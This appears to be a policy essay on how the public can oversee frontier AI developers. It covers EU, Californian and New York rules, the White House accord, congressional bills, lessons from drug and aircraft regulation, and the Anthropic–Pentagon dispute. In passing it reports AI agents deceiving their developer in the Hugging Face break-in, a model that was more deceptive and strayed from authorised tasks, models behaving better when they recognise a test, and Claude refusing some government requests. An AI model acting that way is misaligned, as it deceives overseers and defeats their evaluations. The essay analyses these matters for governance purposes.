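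Most of these private remedies need legislation or a court. An employee who exposes a hidden setting may need a statute to override her confidentiality agreement. Ball's certifiers would need a law to authorise them and grant the protection that makes developers join. The applicants suing Workday rely on civil-rights statutes, the tenants on antitrust law, and LASST on the California legislature's abolition of a defence. Liability is therefore also a form of public oversight, in which judges apply general rules after the harm instead of officials applying specific ones before it.

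There are good reasons to prefer liability, since courts hear both sides and a firm that harms nobody pays nothing. But legislatures and governments still decide how strong that liability is. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission backed Mobley earlier in his case against Workday, which rests on a theory called disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact claims. Private plaintiffs can still bring them, but now with less help from the government.

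## What powers the public now holds over AI firms

Lawsuits mostly come after the harm. Legislators in the EU, California and New York have also written rules in advance for the developers of the most capable models, and in September 2026 President Trump obtained a set of promises from the firms. The table compares these measures, as of early December 2026, with the four powers of democratic oversight.

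| Measure | Know | Authorise | Contest | Correct or punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Officials can demand documents and access to models; the public gets a summary of training data | No | Anyone can complain to the AI Office | Officials can request changes or withdrawal, backed by fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Developers publish safety frameworks and release reports; incident reports go to officials | No | Anyone can report an incident; some employees have whistleblower protection | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation; no power to stop a model |
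| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Similar to California, with faster incident reports | No | No whistleblower protection | Fines, and a new state office that can write rules |
| US Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (signed 29 September 2026) | Auditors report to the firm's own board | No | No | No announced enforcement |

None of these measures requires a developer to get a public body's approval before it releases a model.

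### The European Union's powers

Since August 2025, the AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers must document their models, give businesses that build on them the information they need, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk" under the Act, its developer must also test it, reduce the serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

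Nobody could enforce these duties for a year, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to do so through its AI Office. Under the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission can request documents and information from a developer (*Article 91*), evaluate the developer's model (Article 92), and request that the developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (*Article 93*).

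The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with sales of $50 billion a year, that is up to $1.5 billion. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make commitments the developer offers binding. Article 93 mentions no other party to these talks.

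The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them. The requests covered safety, security and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests but did not name the companies. The public therefore does not know which companies officials are questioning or what answers they receive.

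The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each company that received a letter.

Members of the public can use a new complaint tool, and people who work with developers can use a separate one for whistleblowers. A complaint may start an investigation, but the person who made it has no right to a particular result. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, also reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so the dispute may be about how quickly it did so.

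The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software, until 2 December 2027. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office to contact. Until the rules apply, rejected job applicants have to rely mainly on discrimination law and on Europe's older data-protection law, which gives people some rights against fully automated decisions.

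The EU has also begun to regulate what AI systems may produce. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. Under this rule, X could no longer offer paying subscribers images like those Grok made in January.

### California's and New York's disclosure laws

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties, and all of its penalties, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which contains the legal text, requires these firms to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators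 were involved.

Under the law, each firm writes the standard that the state then enforces. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that fails a certain test, while another promises only to "consider" the result. If both release models that fail, the state can punish the first firm for breaking its promise but may have no case against the second. A developer can also loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law still does some good, because it turns a voluntary promise into one the state can enforce and makes any loosening of that promise public.

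The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also arise from certain causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The law does not cover an assistant that steers a million borrowers towards worse loans.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The definition is narrow. The break-in at Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone and probably did far less than $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI may have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

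California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the public will instead get an anonymised annual summary. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone cause another escape. But the secrecy also means voters have to trust officials to notice a pattern and act on it.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's figures. A firm might still fear bad publicity from a lawsuit, but the penalty alone would hardly affect a decision about a leading model.

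New York's RAISE Act will not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite parts of it, and approved the changes in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate repeats California's statement of purpose almost word for word, including the claim that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

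MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version of New York's law drops outside audits and whistleblower protection and lowers the fines. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's 15 days.

New York's greatest advance may be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office will have authority to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, and charges on large AI developers will help pay for the new work. With its own staff and income, the office can learn from incidents and update its requirements without asking the legislature for a new law each time.

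### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Dario Amodei for Anthropic. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its central principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company should have four layers of control:

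1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially around cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

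The four points resemble how large companies audit their accounts, and they could catch mistakes. *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had ignored staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face incident. A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted on them. But every report goes to the company's own board, and none of the four points commits the company to publish an auditor's findings or send them to a public body.

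The accord's signatories announced no means of enforcing it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the firms' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although its signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. If a firm publicly promised an independent audit and then skipped it, a consumer-protection agency might be able to sue for deception, but the case would be hard to win if the promise did not define "independent" or list what the auditor must test.

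Opinion on the accord was divided. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the dangers. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an accomplishment in itself.

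Developers have since made more promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in early December several of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed ten principles on "human-centred" AI that followed a meeting with King Charles III.

### Who can stop a release

The day before the White House signing, news broke that OpenAI had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a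 later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI's decision to hold back a model after testing it is good evidence that a developer will sometimes withhold a product at a commercial cost. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the pass mark and decided what to do about the result. If its executives had decided to launch the model anyway, no Californian official could have prevented them. The Attorney General could have sued afterwards for up to $1 million per violation if the launch had broken OpenAI's own framework. The European Commission could have asked OpenAI to keep the model off the European market, but only after learning about the test results and assessing them.

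The public also got little information about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI did not release it. California requires developers to publish a report when they release a model, so OpenAI never had to publish one for Astra. If OpenAI used the model internally, it only had to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

Public bodies have sometimes used other laws to stop AI systems already released. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over its sexualised images. Each order applied in only one country. American judges can also order a firm to stop unlawful conduct, and LASST has asked a court for such an order against OpenAI.

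### How much an outside reviewer can see

Anyone deciding whether to stop a model needs to know how dangerous it is, and so far most of the evidence comes from its developer. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their makers' intentions. METR tentatively agreed with the conclusion but not with much of the reasoning. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

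METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to believe that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic deserves some credit for showing unflattering material to METR, a critic that could publish an opinion on it, since many firms would not. But METR had no legal right to the material, and an outside reviewer in this position cannot rule out worse examples in files it has not seen. The European Commission has a major advantage over METR because it can legally demand a developer's documents, although its staff would still need to know what to ask for.

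### Rival bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed giving American officials much stronger powers. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes several of the bills and frameworks, and Jordan Mills describes the one by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner.

| Proposal | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Beyer–Jacobs bill | Government-assigned testers check models before release or wide internal use; developers are liable for foreseeable injuries |
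| Schatz–Warner bill | A permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department; penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day |
| Lieu–Moran proposal | The largest developers keep a working off switch for their most powerful models |
| Casar–Sanders proposal | A ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems |
| Kelly framework | Government experts set hazard levels, and safeguards for each, within six months |
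| Anthropic's draft | Government can block a model by showing a court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

The Schatz–Warner bill would impose a daily penalty, so a five-day violation could cost a firm more than California's maximum penalty for a violation, and a year-long one could cost about $91 million. The Beyer–Jacobs bill would go further by creating a check before release. It would also cover wide use inside a company, so it might apply to models the public never sees.

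The news site Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

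The most important feature of the draft is that the government must prove to a court that catastrophe is imminent before it can stop a model. When nobody can measure a danger well, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. METR's review, for example, found that Anthropic had not shown its models to be safe, but also that they probably posed little risk for the time being. A government could not prove imminent catastrophe with evidence like that, so the model would go ahead. If the developer instead had to prove that the model was safe, as drug companies do, the same evidence might keep it off the market.

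There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's approach, because a government that can block a model on suspicion could use that power against a firm it dislikes, and requiring a judge's approval would make this harder. But courts need not require proof of imminent catastrophe. A bill could, for example, let a judge pause a release for 30 days if officials had substantial evidence of a serious risk and the developer had refused to let them test the model.

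None of the proposals is close to becoming law. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that the technology had made the House's earlier plans obsolete and that agreement was "elusive". Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. California may act sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned an expert report that recommends letting the state order dangerous models to be shut down and having state-licensed auditors continuously monitor the largest developers.

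### What Americans voted on in November 2026

American voters decided some questions about AI directly, but these were about data centres. On 3 November there were 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution.

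These votes show that the public can use a power of approval when the law provides one. A town council can refuse permission for a building, and residents can overrule a council that grants it. However, rejecting a data centre gives a town no more influence over how a chatbot answers its residents. The developer can build elsewhere and run the same model with the same defaults. If enough towns refused, computing power would become scarcer and AI might develop more slowly, but this would delay a model that diagnoses cancer as much as one that steers borrowers.

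Some residents may have voted against a data centre because they dislike AI and had no other way to vote on it. But opponents gave mostly local reasons, so the results are weak evidence of how voters want models to behave.

### Whether democracies ever held large firms to account

Sceptics doubt that AI firms have taken any control away from the public, because they think democracies have never held private economic power to account. On this view, a developer that sets its own rules is doing what oil companies and banks have always done. Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, comes close to this position in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, where he argues that the law has long protected firms from responsibility. Drawing on the EU adviser Paul Nemitz, he points out that large firms can move between countries while regulators cannot, and that governments buying a firm's technology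 have their own reasons to keep it secret.

Veitch thinks AI makes this much worse. Courts judge whether people and companies have broken the law, but an autonomous AI system is not a legal person, has no intentions a court could examine and cannot be deterred by punishment. He concludes that neither democracies nor dictatorships will be able to restrain such systems. This seems too pessimistic. Medicines are not legal persons either, and the law controls them by telling companies what they must do before selling them.

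In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law required the company to test it for safety. Officials could seize the remaining bottles only because the label called the drug an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

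In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), found the evidence of its safety inadequate. Merrell repeatedly pressed her, but she kept asking for more data. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Kelsey, a public official applying a law that elected representatives had passed, had kept a large company's product off the American market.

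Aircraft certification is a less flattering example. American law requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve each new design, but the agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Other countries grounded the plane before the United States did. But once the FAA grounded it, American airlines could not fly it for 20 months, whatever Boeing or its customers wanted.

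The sceptical claim is therefore false as a general statement, though partly true. Public control of drugs came only after people had died, and control of aircraft failed when the regulator relied too heavily on the manufacturer. But in both industries the public gained a power over private firms that it does not have over AI developers in the United States. If people come to rely on AI systems for medical or legal decisions that licensed people and products used to handle, the public could lose some of that control.

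### What would carry over from drugs and aircraft

The most useful feature of drug approval is that the company has to produce the evidence. Companies pay for most trials, and the FDA's reviewers check the data and can reject an application. AI regulators could work the same way, which would let a small staff supervise large firms. Regulators would still need far more money than they have now. By Kornbluh's figures, the American government's AI testing centre has about $10 million a year, while the FDA spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs.

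Thalidomide also showed that requiring approval before sale is not enough. While its application to sell the drug was pending, Merrell gave it to more than a thousand American doctors, supposedly for research, and some of their patients had babies with birth defects. Congress responded in 1962 by bringing drug trials under the FDA's control. The Hugging Face incident showed that AI developers' tests would need similar control.

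Aircraft regulators can ground planes that are already in service. A public body could similarly order a developer to switch off a model that runs on the developer's servers, which would be much quicker than recalling a drug from pharmacies. Such an order would not work for open-weight models that people had already downloaded, and the EU's power to have a model recalled has the same limit.

Testing is in some ways easier with AI than with drugs. If a product passes *n* independent tests without a single failure, then with 95% confidence

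failure rate < 3/*n*

A trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers a certain side effect suggests that fewer than one patient in 1,000 would suffer it. To show that a model fails less than once in a million requests, a tester would need three million requests without a failure. A computer can send a model that many requests, though no drug company could recruit that many patients for a trial.

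The tests have to resemble real use, which is harder to achieve for a general-purpose model than for a drug. A drug has a fixed chemical formula and an approved purpose, such as lowering blood pressure. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of purposes, with instructions its developer has never seen, and an update may change its behaviour next month. Researchers have also found that models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better in it, in which case the three million clean results would not show how the model behaves in real use.

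Drug reviewers have an agreed measure of success, but there is none for a chatbot's answer to a political question. Drug-style approval therefore suits dangers that almost everybody recognises, such as help with biological weapons or unauthorised hacking. It would be a poor way to settle disputes about values, for which some people propose assemblies of ordinary citizens.

### Delay

Opponents of prior approval worry most about delay. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it. The best open-weight AI model is only about three months behind the leaders, so a model that waited ten months for approval could be worse than models anyone can download by the time it was released. Careful developers would lose customers to developers in countries with no such rule.

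Delay also hurts people who would have benefited. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and he blamed the law. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and that some of the missing drugs would not have worked. Still, patients die when a good medicine is held back, and they are harder to identify than those killed by a bad drug.

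A simple calculation shows when a review is worth the wait. Let *p* be the chance that a model would cause a disaster, *c* the chance that the review would catch and prevent it, and *H* the damage in dollars. If the public gains *B* dollars a month from the model and the review takes *d* months, the review is worthwhile when

*p* × *c* × *H* > *B* × *d*

Suppose a model would bring benefits of $200 million a month, so the delay from a three-month review would cost $600 million. If the model could cause a disaster that does $100 billion of damage, and the review has an even chance of catching it, the review pays for itself when the chance of disaster is above 1.2%. With a two-week review, that threshold falls to about 0.2%. If the worst disaster the model could cause would do only $1 billion of damage, the three-month review would not be worthwhile even if the disaster were certain.

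Judging by these invented numbers, approval seems to make sense only for models that could do enormous damage, and fast reviews seem very important. AI tests can run day and night, so a review might take weeks, while a drug review takes months. Small updates could go ahead without a new review unless they changed what the model could do.

### Expertise and the protection of large firms

Trump raised a version of the expertise objection when he said at the White House, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." Developers know their own systems best and can pay engineers far more than a government can. In the calculation above, a less competent reviewer with only a 10% chance of catching the disaster would raise the three-month review's break-even point from 1.2% to 6%. An incompetent review could even do harm if the public took its approval as proof of safety.

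In its review, METR, a small organisation with access to the right documents, found weaknesses in the reasoning of one of the richest AI firms. But METR also thought existing methods might fail to detect a serious problem, and a government reviewer would have the same trouble. For now, an approving body could demand specific evidence, such as tests of how well a model can be contained, but it could not honestly certify that a leading model is safe.

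Prior approval may also protect large firms, which could lobby for rules that keep rivals out, as Chilson and Rinehart warn. If approval cost $20 million per model, that would equal 0.2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter, but a new firm with $100 million would have to spend a fifth of it.

California deals with this by exempting smaller developers, but as training methods improve, these firms will be able to build models as capable as today's regulated ones. DeepSeek's V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 although its training took only about 3% of the calculations needed to reach California's threshold. The legislature acknowledged this danger in SB 53, which requires a state department to recommend each year from 2027 whether to change the definitions. A threshold based on what a model can do would target the risk more directly, but a firm might not know whether it had crossed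 it until after training and testing the model. Public funding for the tests would let a small firm with a dangerous model face the same scrutiny as a large one without going bankrupt.

A power to stop models in an emergency would avoid most of the delay and expense of requiring permission before release. It would work only if officials found out about problems in time. The FAA learns of an airliner crash within hours, but subtle security flaws in code written by a model might go unnoticed for months. Even after discovering a critical incident, a developer in California usually has 15 days to report it, and the developer is the first to judge whether an incident counts as critical.

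## Whether government control counts as democratic control

The public usually oversees companies through a government, but officials may want a developer to do things that many voters would oppose. In February 2026 the Trump administration tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the American military could use Claude, and both sides said they were defending democracy.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

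The fullest account of the dispute is in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But the terms always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks targets by itself. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits.

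The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security risk at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select targets, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

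On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, although the second implied it was essential. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

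On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training contained almost the same complaint about "unelected tech leaders", but its signatories wanted to restrain AI, whereas Hegseth wanted to remove restraints on its use.

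Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei emailed him that "we are very close here" to a new contract, just after calling the company an unacceptable threat in a memo.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

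| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 defence procurement law | A 2018 law on government technology purchases |
| Whose sabotage the law covers | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
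| Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The different wording explains part of the disagreement, since a court can more easily apply "any person" than "an adversary" to an American company. But the courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motives. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She relied on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and the Pentagon's memo blamed the growing risk on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She did not question the Pentagon's freedom to buy from someone else.

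In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that relying on Claude was risky. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

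Judge Lin's order makes these incidents look less serious. One set of refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute about the operation began with an executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. When evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, officials argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned".

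The Pentagon made a version of the transfer argument about itself when it complained in its memo of having to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", with possible hidden biases. This is a reasonable worry about any developer, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. The Pentagon can at least test each new model before using it and threaten the developer if it dislikes the result, while a job applicant ranked by the same kind of model can do neither.

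Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), objects that the D.C. Circuit judges relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements suggest it had other threats in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

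On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that supporters of the request included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

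Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law. Judge Lin ruled against the wider measures, including the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. Neither court had to decide whether the military should use AI to choose targets or monitor Americans.

### The argument that a firm's refusal is private rule

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Spelled out, the argument is:

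1. Voters elect the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may lawfully do.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use overrules that decision.
3. Voters cannot remove the supplier's executives.
4. The supplier's limits are therefore a form of private rule.

The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the D.C. case, made a similar argument. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* holds that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the people, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Joel Thayer, the institute's senior fellow who filed the brief, also wants more public rules for AI firms. His position is consistent because he wants elected governments to set the limits in both cases.

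The third premise is plainly true. The first assumes that Congress has considered the uses in question and that courts can stop officials who go too far. Otherwise, "lawful" means only that no law forbids a use. No federal statute banned autonomous weapons when the dispute began. The main restriction was a Pentagon directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite that directive.

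Surveillance law has similar gaps. American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, although they would need one to demand much of the same data from a phone company. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this, but the Senate did not vote on it. Courts are a weak safeguard when surveillance is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to one surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government was likely monitoring them.

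Whether a supplier's refusal amounts to private rule depends on how many suppliers there are. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI agreed to a deal within hours of the deadline. A supplier has no veto if its customer can switch to another the same day. If only one firm could build a model that the military needed, its refusal would come much closer to private rule, and the government's case would be far stronger.

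### The argument that a firm's refusal can be a check

People who side with Anthropic can argue as follows:

1. An elected executive acts for the public only within laws that a legislature has passed and courts can enforce.
2. Congress had not specifically authorised either of the uses that Anthropic refused.
3. A firm may lawfully decline to sell a service for a particular purpose.
4. Its refusal slows the executive down and makes the disagreement public, which gives Congress, courts and voters a chance to act.

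Private refusals have long restrained governments, though officials have run into them more often than they have relied on them. Doctors refuse to take part in executions, for example, and newspapers refuse to name their sources. The argument for such refusals appeals to people with quite different views of regulation. Dean Ball, who proposed private certifiers for AI developers, joined a brief supporting Anthropic, and employees of OpenAI and Google joined a separate brief supporting the company.

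The second premise is weaker than it looks. Legislatures do not approve each tool an army uses, and a military could not function if it needed a new law for every piece of software. Judge Lin found Trump's order retaliatory but rejected Anthropic's separate claim that he had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had barely argued it. The objection that he acted without new legislation therefore did not succeed in court.

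This reading assumes the legislature is too slow or divided to set limits, but will do so once a firm draws attention to the problem. It also assumes courts will protect the firm from punishment in the meantime. The California ruling supports that second assumption, but the D.C. ruling undermines it. Even if the firm eventually wins, the victory may come late. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during the case, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the needs of a military at war, as MeriTalk reported.

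The bigger problem is that a firm can refuse for bad reasons as freely as for good ones. Suppose a developer barred tax inspectors from using its model to find hidden income. Nothing in the four premises distinguishes this refusal from Anthropic's, so anyone who accepts the argument should be prepared to defend both. People who cheered Anthropic probably did so because they agreed with the limits it set.

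Some of Anthropic's reasons are easier to defend than others. Amodei's statement that Claude could not reliably choose targets is a claim about what the product can do, like a ladder maker's weight rating. Reporting such a limit is not an exercise of power over customers, and the Pentagon could have tested the claim. Anthropic's other reason was that removing the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", but an AI company has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow, so voters have no reason to defer to it on that question.

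Having many rival suppliers weakens this argument too. If the Pentagon can quickly replace Anthropic, Anthropic's refusal is a weak check on the government as well as a weak veto. The refusal mattered mainly through publicity, which probably helped push OpenAI to amend its own military contract.

The government's best claim is therefore that it may choose its suppliers, which Anthropic never disputed. That claim does not justify punishing or compelling a supplier that refuses. Congress could settle the underlying disagreement by legislating on autonomous weapons and bulk surveillance, whichever way it decided. If Congress openly authorised those uses, a firm that kept its limits could still decline the work, but it would find it harder to claim that it was protecting democracy.

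### How organised firms can outweigh voters

Both readings depend on the legislature to express what the public wants. Public-choice economists, who study politicians and voters as people pursuing their own interests, doubt that it reliably does. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

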